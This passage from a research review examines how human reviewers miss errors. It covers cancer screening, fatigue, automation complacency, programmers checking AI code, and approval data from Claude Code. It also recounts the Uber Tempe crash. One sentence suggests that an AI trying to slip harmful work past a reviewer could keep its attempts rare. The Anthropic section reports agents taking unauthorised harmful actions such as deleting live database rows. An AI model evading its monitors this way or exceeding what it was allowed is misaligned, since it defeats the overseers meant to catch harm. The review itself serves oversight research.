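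Some suspicious cases were also read ahead of their turn. Readers correctly flagged 7.2 cancers per thousand readings in the first three positions of a session, compared with 3.8 after the 66th, apparently because radiographers or the first reader had sometimes warned the next reader about these cases. Backmann and colleagues dropped the first three positions from their model. But if obvious cancers still tended to come early, the later ones would have been harder to see, and the hit rate would have fallen even if the readers hadn't changed.

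Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries became stricter but started from different points on the ROC curve. The curve is steep at the left, where readers flag only glaring cases, and flattens towards the right, where they flag nearly anything odd. A reader who becomes stricter on the flat part recalls many fewer healthy women and misses few additional cancers, whereas one who does so on the steep part misses many more cancers for each unnecessary recall avoided.

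An Australian experiment shows that radiologists can miss many more cancers when they recall fewer cases. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, radiologists who could recall as many cases as they liked had a median hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 19%. When they could recall only 10% of cases, false alarms fell to 5%, but hits fell to 55%.

It isn't clear that English readers were on a flatter part of the curve than Norwegian readers. Early in a session they flagged about 4.3% of healthy women, a slightly smaller share than the Norwegians did, so they were not obviously more willing to recall women. England screens women every three years and Norway every two, so English cancers may have been larger and easier to see. The English data are also consistent with a fall like Norway's, so the two countries' results may not really differ.

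### What may keep screening readers steady

Either way, the decline over a couple of hours was small compared with what many laboratory studies of vigilance would predict. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues offer several reasons. A mammogram stays in view until the reader decides, unlike a double step of Mackworth's clock. Readers set their own pace and choose their own breaks. They also care about finding disease, whereas laboratory volunteers watch for a signal only because an experimenter asked them to.

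Expertise may help too. Specialists can sometimes sense that an image is abnormal within a quarter of a second, which could guide their search and make a shorter look less risky. Readers in England must examine mammograms from at least 5,000 women a year. Every month, their centres review cancers that emerged between screenings, so readers learn about some of their misses. The factory inspectors did better when they heard about the faults they had passed, but few companies give the people who check their AI systems anything comparable.

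We can't tell from these records which protection matters most, because all the readers had most of them. There is some indirect evidence about speed. Norwegian radiologists took a median of 35 seconds at the 10th position and 23 seconds at the 150th, and Backmann and colleagues estimate that faster reading explained 17% of the fall in detected cancers. English readers took longer over each case, so they may have had more time to spare.

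Results from radiologists in laboratory sessions are more mixed. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, as described by Backmann and colleagues, found that readers caught less disease and raised fewer false alarms as they worked through 60 to 100 chest or bone images. Readers showed no such change over sequences of 27 to 50 mammograms. All the sets contained far more disease than readers would see in a clinic.

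Readers may become stricter partly because, as Backmann and colleagues suggest, a long run of normal mammograms makes them expect another. In England, the recall rate started at about 5% when readers returned after at least eight hours away, or 4.7% when shorter breaks were included, and then fell again each time. Even for someone who reads thousands of mammograms a year, the last hundred cases may influence a decision more than the general knowledge that cancer is rare.

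The English results suggest that when the insurance clerk raises fewer objections in the afternoon, the clerk may have stopped raising pointless queries and isn't necessarily letting more errors through.

### Long shifts and nights

Two hours of reading is a small part of a hospital shift. *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 2.9 million examinations that radiologists at an American company read remotely in 2015. Reviewers found major discrepancies in 4,294 examinations, or 0.15%. These errors occurred nine hours into the shift on average and peaked between the 10th and 12th hours. If errors had been spread evenly over a ten-hour shift, the average would have been five hours. Radiologists may have read more examinations late in a shift, which could explain part of the difference.

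Hanna and colleagues also link errors to heavy workloads, since shifts with a major error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts. This is weaker evidence than it looks. A shift with twice as many examinations offers twice as many chances to make an error, even if the radiologist is just as careful. If every examination carried the same small risk, the average number of examinations in shifts with an error would be about

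μ + σ² / μ

where μ is the average for all shifts and σ is the standard deviation. With Hanna's figures of 67.6 and 60.2, that gives 121, almost exactly what the company's records show. Busy radiologists may well make more errors per examination, but this comparison gives no sign of it.

*Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) reviews several smaller studies that also found worse performance after long hours. Ruutiainen and colleagues checked 8,062 images read by ten trainees on shifts of more than ten hours, and found major discrepancies in 2% of reports from the last two hours, compared with 1% of earlier reports. In another experiment, 12 radiologists read bone X-rays once during the day and once after a night shift. Their accuracy score was 0.926 during the day and 0.806 after the night shift.

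An ordinary working day has a smaller effect than a night without sleep. Krupinski and colleagues had 40 radiologists and trainees look for fractures before and after a day in the clinic, and the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.885 to 0.852. When they repeated the test with chest scans, trainees' accuracy fell from 79% to 75%, but fully qualified radiologists did no worse. In a third study, 20 radiologists who had worked for eight hours and 20 who were fresh found major fractures equally well. Experience may protect people from the effects of a normal day, though perhaps not from those of lost sleep.

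Comparisons of day and night work are less consistent. AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* reports a study by Patel and colleagues in which 32 junior specialists made errors that affected care in 2% of body scans by day and 3% at night. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites a much smaller difference for X-rays, ultrasound and CT, with major discrepancies in 0.13% of daytime examinations and 0.14% of overnight ones. For MRI and scans of blood vessels, the rates were 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight. Night cases may also be more urgent or complex, so fatigue may not explain all of these differences.

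At the hospital described in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, supervisors corrected slightly fewer emergency reports at night than during the day, although the difference could be chance. Its radiologists wrote about 20 reports an hour at night, compared with 26 during the day. The hospital also limited them to working 12 hours in a row and required 24 hours of rest before a night shift and 48 hours after it. These arrangements may have prevented the usual decline, but the study had no comparison group without them.

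## Experiments on people checking automated and AI output

Radiologists and baggage screeners mostly look at raw evidence, whereas reviewers of AI output check work that a machine has already finished, usually knowing that the machine has a good record. These reviewers can miss an error because errors are rare, because they trust the machine, or because the error is hard to see.

Suppose the insurance clerk approves a letter citing a nonexistent policy clause. If the clerk would have caught the error in a week when one letter in five was wrong, the clerk missed it because errors were rare. If the clerk would have caught it in a new trainee's letter, the cause was trust in the AI. If the clerk would have approved the letter even after a warning that it contained a mistake, the error was hard to see. More than one of these causes can apply to the same letter.

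Rarity and trust are hard to separate because people tend to trust a machine that is seldom wrong. In the ideal-observer rule, the criterion depends on how common the reviewer thinks errors are. Suppose the clerk's AI is wrong once in a thousand decisions, but the clerk comes to believe it is wrong once in ten thousand. With the same costs, the criterion moves by ln(10)/3.1, or about 0.74, and the clerk's miss rate rises from 30% to nearly 60%, although errors are no rarer than before. An experimenter can change trust alone by changing what people believe about the source of the work, whereas making the machine fail less often usually changes both trust and rarity.

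### Machines that seldom fail

Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system that has usually been right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance in 1993. Their volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers also had to correct any faults it missed. The system caught a constant 87.5% of faults for some volunteers and a constant 56.25% for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two rates.

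After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than people whose system's reliability kept changing. Failures were roughly as common in both conditions, so rarity can't explain the difference. People seem to have checked less once the system became predictable. But when they had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability changed. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having something else to do. A programmer who writes emails while an AI agent works also has a second task, but the clerk, who only reviews, may be less prone to complacency.

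In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman made failures much rarer, using automation that failed only once in a half-hour session. People with several tasks to manage often missed the failure, and they were more likely to miss it late in the session than early. Such an experiment is closer than most to the clerk's experience, but it yields only one hit or miss per volunteer, so measuring a miss rate precisely takes a large number of people.

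*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand and watched several displays for failures. The studies also tested whether people noticed a single failure over three sessions. As reliability rose, people trusted the automation more and monitored it less well, and realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring. They also got worse at monitoring the system as they gained experience with it, which suggests that reviewers may not improve with practice. Displays that were harder to interpret also led to poorer monitoring.

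These results fit all three causes. A more reliable system fails less often and people trust it more, while a more complex display makes failures harder to see. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, found that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation monitored it less well. This suggests that trust matters, but the finding is a correlation across people, and trusting people may differ from wary ones in other ways.

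### Malicious emails at three rates

Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock (2018) came closer to isolating the effect of rarity. Their volunteers did simulated clerical work with 300 emails containing sensitive personal information, and some of the emails were attacks. Each volunteer faced an attack rate of 1%, 5% or 20%. Attacks at the 1% rate were significantly more likely to succeed. As attacks became rarer, accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, as it did in the airport phone game.

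The experiment had only 33 students, according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019), an article by a company that sells security training. Students at the 1% rate received only three attacks each. If the three groups were equal in size, the result for rare attacks depends on 11 people and 33 attack emails, and a single student who missed all three would raise the group's miss rate by nine percentage points. Students at the 20% rate saw 60 attacks each, so part of their advantage may have come from practice at recognizing them.

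The direction of the result is more certain than its size. Sawyer (2015) had already found that people were more accurate when targets were more frequent in simulations of driving, cyberattacks and battlefield decisions. In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer reports that people monitoring for cyberattacks did better when attacks were more likely and worse when events came faster. In the airport studies, screeners also missed more when bags came quickly.

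Sawyer and Hancock call the wider problem a "prevalence paradox": as automation removes more attacks, the person becomes more likely to miss those that remain. They suggest that an attacker could exploit this by deliberately keeping attacks rare. An AI system trying to get harmful work past a reviewer might do best with the same tactic.

### Work that a machine has already checked

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI makes people try less hard. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs and gave some of the recruiters recommendations from an AI system whose quality he varied at random. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse AI. They also spent less time on each CV and were more likely to accept the recommended candidate automatically.

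The economic account of checking predicts that a sensible worker will spend less time on better drafts. The loss of accuracy is harder to explain this way, because a worker who judged the AI's quality correctly should have done at least as well with the better system. Recruiters may have trusted that system too much, or they may have cared less than Dell'Acqua did about choosing the right candidate. The AI's quality determined both how often it was wrong and how much people relied on it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of trust from the effect of errors being rare.

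In a 2023 experiment by Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, half the participants inspected circuit boards alone. The other half received boards on which a robot had already marked the defects it found. The robot was fairly reliable but missed five defects. People working with it found an average of 3.3 of those five, while people working alone found 4.2, so the miss rate was 34% with the robot and 16% without.

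Both groups inspected nearly the whole surface of each board and described their effort as high. Those who worked with the robot seem to have kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw. A record of which pages a reviewer opened, or how far the reviewer scrolled, would not reveal this lapse. Cymek and colleagues interpret the lapse as social loafing, in which people put in less effort when they share a task. But the rarity of unmarked defects may also have contributed, because the robot had already marked most defects, so people working with it had fewer left to find than people working alone.

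Melina Kunar's group has studied the same situation with cancers. Volunteers with no medical training search mammograms into which the researchers have pasted a few tumours. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* used 20 in 500 images. In earlier experiments, Kunar and colleagues added prompts like those of computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas. People found more cancers when a prompt was correct. When the software left a cancer unmarked, they tended to miss it more often than people without prompts.

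Some of that reliance makes sense. Suppose 40 of 1,000 images show cancer, and the software marks 36 of those along with 60 healthy images. Only four of the 904 unmarked images show cancer, a prevalence of 0.4% compared with 4% in the full set. Even a reader who doesn't especially trust the software would be right to demand stronger evidence before reporting a cancer in an unmarked image, though a hospital might still prefer more false alarms to missed cancers.

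*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person overlooks something the machine left out. It reviews experiments on errors of commission in aviation and medicine. Junior doctors' accuracy in reading heart traces fell from 57% to 48% when a system gave them deliberately wrong interpretations. In a larger study using written cases, accurate AI raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, but systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations reduced the loss to 9.1 points, but this reduction was not statistically significant.

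These doctors became less accurate after seeing bad advice, so at least some of them must have been able to spot the errors. Wrong advice was also common in the studies, which leaves trust as the most likely cause. Stein also describes pilots who shut down an engine in a simulator because of a false automated alert, after saying they wouldn't. What reviewers say about how carefully they would check an AI is therefore weak evidence of what they will do.

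### Programmers and defects that pass the tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, followed 36 people through the whole process of checking an AI agent's code. For each of six short Python tasks, such as totalling a customer's charges, the agent wrote code that the person could read, edit, try on examples or ask the agent about. The code had to pass automated checks before the person could hand it over. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't guarantee correct code.

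In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a defect that made the checks fail, and a comment exposed the problem. In the remaining two, the code was wrong but passed the checks (a silent defect). People fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 such tasks with a usable result (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

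The rarity of defects can't explain these misses, because two thirds of the tasks began with defective code. Even when the agent's code passed the checks at once, it contained a defect in half of those tasks. Participants may still have expected code that passes its tests to be fine, because it usually is in everyday work. One participant, who had felt sure of three solutions and then learned that one was wrong, began to suspect "a trap in the questions" and checked more carefully.

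The defects themselves made a large difference:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merged classes that were back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Dropped people who attended several classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first status instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Waitlist | Kept the first request listed instead of the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
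| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Silent defects were equally common in all these tasks, and the same agent wrote the code, but the share that people fixed ranged from 8% to 75%. With only 12 people per task, the true rates are uncertain, but the 95% confidence intervals for the hardest and easiest tasks (about 0–38% and 43–95%) don't overlap. How hard an error was to see therefore mattered a great deal. The wrong version of the Conflicts code differed from a correct one by a single "less than or equal to" sign, and a person would find the problem only by considering two classes that share a boundary. People's confidence hardly varied with the difficulty of the task.

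### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues coded the participants' messages and tests to find out what went wrong in each of the 43 failures:

| What the person did | Failures |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
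| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, people went beyond the required checks, but much of this work could not have exposed the defect. A useful test for Billing was to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the total came to zero. Rerunning the example or telling the agent to check its own code might reassure the person without testing refunds.

In 34 of the 43 failures, the programmer never produced any evidence of the defect. Similarly, people searching displays often miss targets they never looked at. But the programmers often had the faulty line on the screen, and to examine it properly they had to think of a case in which it would fail.

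The 61% failure rate also includes four defects that people recognised but failed to fix. If only unnoticed defects count as misses, the miss rate was 39 out of 71, or 55%. Without a count of mistaken objections to correct code, we can't tell how much of this rate reflects reluctance to object (criterion) and how much reflects difficulty telling faulty code from correct code (sensitivity).

Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to go beyond the required checks in the second round, but their checks were better at exposing the defects, and they understood the results better. Practice may have contributed to the improvement, and so may learning that they had missed defects in the agent's work, although their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17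 to 4.09.

The effect of a visible failure was less certain. Within each round, people fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure and 40% of those that came after it. But they fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after the visible failure, compared with 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If this difference is real, a single correct task was enough to remove the benefit of seeing a failure, which is discouraging for the clerk, who sees hundreds of correct results between errors.

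The evidence for that is thin. Only six people contributed the 11 tasks, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The published counts also don't quite agree. A 40% success rate on the 35 tasks after a visible failure means 14 successes, but the two groups' successes, 12 and 1, add up to 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, its result becomes 2 of 11, and a standard exact test gives a p-value of about 0.14 for the difference between the groups.

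Some other measures distinguished good checking from bad. People spent 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks when they succeeded and 5.8 minutes when they failed, though repairing a defect also takes time. They also spent more of their time not typing when they succeeded (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Gaze and heart-rate measurements were of little use in telling good checking from bad.

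People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. But someone who has just found a defect has good reason to feel thorough, so a manager couldn't safely rely on a high rating before the result was known.

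Participants with more Python skill fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A person can learn to delegate work to an agent without learning to check it, and agents let people produce code they could not have written themselves.

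Trust probably played a part too. In interviews before the main experiment, one regular AI user described checking a system's work at first, then stopping once it had proved good. But the main experiment didn't vary trust. Everyone worked with the same agent and got the same description of it, so the experiment can't show how many more defects people would have found in a colleague's code.

### The same mistake under two names

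Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested the effect of attributing work to a human or an AI. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. Half the teachers read that a human colleague had given the mark, and the others that an AI grader had. The mark was always wrong. For some teachers, the student had four of five answers right and deserved 8, and for the rest, the student had one right and deserved 2. A list showed which answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out.

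Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. When the student deserved 8, a teacher who left the mark at 5 would be three points off, and the average error was 1.39 points with the human label and 1.59 with the AI label. These averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%, but the researchers report a 22% larger error with the AI label, based on a regression estimate of 0.30 points. When the student deserved 2, the label made no statistically reliable difference.

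Most of the error was unrelated to AI. When the harsh mark was attributed to a colleague, teachers still corrected only about half of the harshness on average. Reviewers who see someone else's answer first tend to stay close to it, whoever gave it, and the AI label modestly strengthened that tendency in one of the two cases.

On average, teachers rated the AI's ability, fairness and responsibility lower than the human grader's. But when the mark was too harsh, teachers who rated the AI's ability and responsibility more highly were more likely to leave its mark unchanged. Goulas and colleagues calculate that these ratings explain over half of the label's effect. But teachers gave the ratings after choosing their own mark, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made. People may also find a strict machine more believable than a lenient one. For the clerk, this could mean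 that a wrongly refused claim gets past review more easily than a wrongly approved one.

Each teacher judged only one exercise, so they had no long run of correct marks to make them complacent, and the mistake was easy to see. The experiment is therefore a good test of the label's effect on its own. It doesn't measure how much trust people develop after months with a system that is nearly always right, which could be a much larger effect.

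### Doctors and drafted text

Doctors' replies to patients are closer to the clerk's work. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care doctors answered patients' messages using AI drafts, and the researchers had put errors into four of the drafts. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of these errors. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the faulty version unchanged.

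Errors were much more common in this simulation than the clerk's errors are, so rarity is unlikely to explain much of the result. Doctors' trust in the drafts and the difficulty of seeing the errors both might. A doctor who hasn't met the patient may not notice that a draft relies on an outdated detail in the record. The simulation had no comparison in which a human assistant had written the same drafts.

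The drafts that doctors receive in practice may also be less reliable than outsiders expect. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that in real pilots, few clinicians adopted the drafts and nearly all drafts needed editing before sending. Clinicians who have to edit nearly every draft have little chance to become complacent. The risk of complacency may grow as the drafts improve and few need editing.

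Human checking can work well when errors are common and visible. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites research in which checking speech-recognition notes cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes nonsense of its sentence, so a reader can catch it without knowing what the patient said. The same paper warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find because the clinician has to recognise that something is absent. For example, a note that leaves out an allergy reads as smoothly as one for a patient who has none.

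A safety argument that applied the speech-recognition figures to a modern AI system would probably give the reviewer too much credit. As the software improves, the remaining errors become rarer and may also change in kind. Garbled words disappear first because they are easy for both people and machines to detect, while omissions and plausible inventions remain. A reviewer who is as careful as before, and trusts the system no more, could therefore miss a larger share of the errors.

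### What is still missing

Sawyer and Hancock's experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of rarity, but its emails weren't AI output. Bailey and Scerbo studied highly reliable systems, but people's trust rose with reliability. Goulas and colleagues isolated the effect of an AI label, and the differences between the programming tasks show how much visibility matters. None of the experiments on AI text or code had an error rate nearly as low as one in a thousand. Two thirds of the programmers' tasks began with a defect, and every teacher saw a wrong mark. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, students searched an AI-written report of about 1,200 words that contained 12 planted errors, about one per hundred words.

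As in other prevalence experiments, realistic error rates would make the sessions impractically long. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, which used equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine emails, acknowledges the same problem. At the clerk's pace and error rate, a volunteer would need 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work, to see 20 errors. Most volunteers would not stay that long, and those who did might be unusually patient.

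Differences in pace also widen the gap. Stein points out that most research on automation bias comes from settings where people decide in seconds or minutes, while a technical review of a nuclear plant can take months. A reviewer with more time can check independently, but after years of good results an office may decide that checking is unnecessary. Stein's warnings about this rest mainly on evidence from faster work, because regulators have only begun to use AI for such reviews.

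A large employer could run a better experiment by spreading the work over many people. Suppose 200 clerks who know that errors are rare each review 400 decisions in a day, with errors, some subtle and some glaring, planted in one decision per thousand. Half the clerks believe that an AI wrote the decisions, and the other half believe that colleagues did. Each group would see about 40 errors. If a group missed 12 of its 40, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would run from about 17% to 47%. That interval is wide, but the data would come from people checking text at a realistic error rate. Repeating the day with the same errors plus many others would show how much of the miss rate was due to rarity.

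## Records, surveys and accidents from AI review in use

Records from AI review in use come from people checking real output at real error rates. They are a good source on how reviewers work but a much weaker one on what reviewers miss, because missed errors usually go unrecorded.

### How many systems rely on a person

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build AI agents, 86 of whom described a system in production or on trial. Their main finding, repeated in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, is that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation.

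That figure covers only 31 of the 86 systems, because every question was optional, so 74% means 23 systems. Even if those 31 were typical, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 86%. Respondents could tick every method that gave them confidence in their system's output, not just the main one. The human methods included red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, so ticking one doesn't always mean that somebody checks the daily output. About half the respondents (52%) ticked methods that use an AI model as a judge, and most of those ticked a human method too.

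In interviews, Pan and colleagues found that people often make the final decision. For example, an agent may recommend a fix for a computer fault, and an engineer decides whether to carry it out. Some teams have an AI judge score each output, send the low-scoring ones to experts and check a random sample of the rest. If the judge works reasonably well, errors will be fairly common in the low-scoring outputs, which should help the experts. Errors the judge misses end up among the high-scoring outputs, where they are rare and people check only a sample.

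AHRQ, a US health agency, calls the clinician who reviews AI output "the final filter" and warns that people are not always effective or consistent in that role. Bankers have similar worries. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports that the firm Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. The most common answer, at 34%, was reviewers' tendency to defer to the AI, followed by misaligned incentives at 27%. These answers are opinions and don't measure how many errors the banks' reviewers miss.

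### What people do with permission requests

The most detailed usage figures come from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, long asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%, so the rejection rate had fallen from 7% to 3%. The agent may have made fewer bad requests, users may have become less careful, or the two figures may cover different groups of users.

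Many actions never reach a person. By June 2026, about half of the command-line version's active users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for permission, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with these requests switched off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

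That may be right, but not every interruption means the user caught an error. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data also covered only people who had signed up since September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by February was averaging about five a day, so the experienced users were unusually heavy users, who may have been readier to trust the agent from the start.

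### Why 97% approval proves little

If 99% of an agent's requests are sound, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. The approval rate alone can't distinguish that reviewer from one who rejects 1% at random. The invented cases below all involve 1,000 requests and an approval rate of 97%:

| Unsound requests | Unsound requests rejected | Sound requests rejected | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 0% |
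| 10 | 5 | 25 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 100% |

People reject sound requests for many reasons, such as changing their minds about what they want. When errors are rare, these rejections can far outnumber the ones that catch errors. The insurance clerk, who misses 30% of errors, approves 99.43% of decisions. If the clerk missed every error but raised the same 500 mistaken objections, the approval rate would be 99.50%, a difference no manager would notice.

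An approval rate shows that people missed errors only when errors are more common than rejections. If 6% of requests were unsound and people rejected only 3%, they must have missed at least half of the unsound ones. But truly dangerous commands are probably much rarer than 3%, in which case the approval rate doesn't show that people missed any.

Anthropic argues that a 97% approval rate suggests many users click through by reflex, and points out that the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans. Those rejections show that people are willing to say no. But a safe plan may still not be what the user wanted, so users have more good reasons to reject plans. Better evidence of careless approval comes from a controlled trial in the same post, in which 1,053 paid testers stopped a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time.

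### Looking again at approved work

Learning what reviewers miss in practice requires re-examining work they approved. Anthropic came close to doing this with Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data, and had a model grade how much harm the agent had done in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in which an automated checker, called auto mode, had made the decisions.

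So serious mistakes do get past people who are supposed to approve each step. But 6.3% is not a miss rate, because there is no matching count of the harmful requests that users refused. It also covers only the sessions that the safety system flagged. If the system flagged one session in a hundred and overlooked no harmful ones, the share of all sessions with serious harm would be 0.063%. Some of the harmful actions may also have run under a user's standing rule, without anyone seeing a request.

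The comparison with auto mode is even weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in the work they did as well as in who checked it. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans have used auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

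A proper audit would check a random sample of everything people had approved against the original evidence. According to American Banker, the consultant Leigh Coney advises companies to audit AI outputs, identify the errors that reviewers missed and work out why they passed. Finding rare errors this way takes a lot of checking. Of the 99,430 decisions that the clerk approves in a year, 30 are wrong, or one in about 3,300. An auditor who rechecked 1,000 of them would have a 74% chance of finding no errors. Finding none would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.3% among approved decisions, or some 300 wrong ones. That is three times as many errors as the AI made, so the audit could not rule out that the clerk had missed all of them.

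To find ten missed errors, the auditor would have to recheck about 33,000 decisions. Errors would also be only a third as common in the auditor's pile as in the clerk's, because the clerk has already removed most of them, so the auditor would be even more likely to miss those that remained.

Most organisations instead keep a log of the mistakes that somebody noticed. To test its automated checker, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee had authorised. Each case was included because the employee had refused the action or because it came to light afterwards, so the collection leaves out any harmful action that an employee approved and nobody noticed. The checker let through 17% of the 52, but its miss rate for mistakes that people tend to overlook could be quite different. A company that estimated its reviewers' miss rate from such a log would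 probably get a figure that was too low, for the same reason.

### The death in Tempe

Some misses are recorded because they result in a death. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the system failed. Because a camera in the car was pointed at the operator, the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives an unusually exact account of what she was doing when she failed to prevent the crash.

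The operator's phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five. She started to steer away 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

Uber's system had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency with 1.2 seconds left, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed in this delay because of concerns about false alarms, and the system did not warn the operator during it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator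 would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

The operator had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's test cars had covered it about 50,000 times. The NTSB cited research, including the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, to argue that people monitor automation less well when it seldom fails. It concluded that humans are "very poor" at watching an automated system for failures, and it called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

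This explanation is plausible, but one crash cannot confirm it. Nobody knows whether the operator would have watched television in a car that needed her help every few minutes. Streaming a show is also a choice, which fits the economic account of checking better than it fits a gradual loss of attention.

The video also shows that a clean record can be weak evidence that an operator was watching the road. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. Nothing happened, and the glance came to light only because of the crash. Uber's managers rarely looked at the videos, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones, but with so few checks, the true number could have been much higher. NTSB found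 no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

Uber had also come to depend more on each operator. Its test cars originally carried two people, but Uber removed the second about five months before the crash. It also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, the emergency braking avoided hitting the woman in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

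Uber stopped testing on public roads and resumed nine months later with two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. It also left less for the operator to catch. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and Uber's own system no longer delayed emergency braking and could now predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. The cars drove at no more than 25 miles an hour, which gave everyone more time to react.

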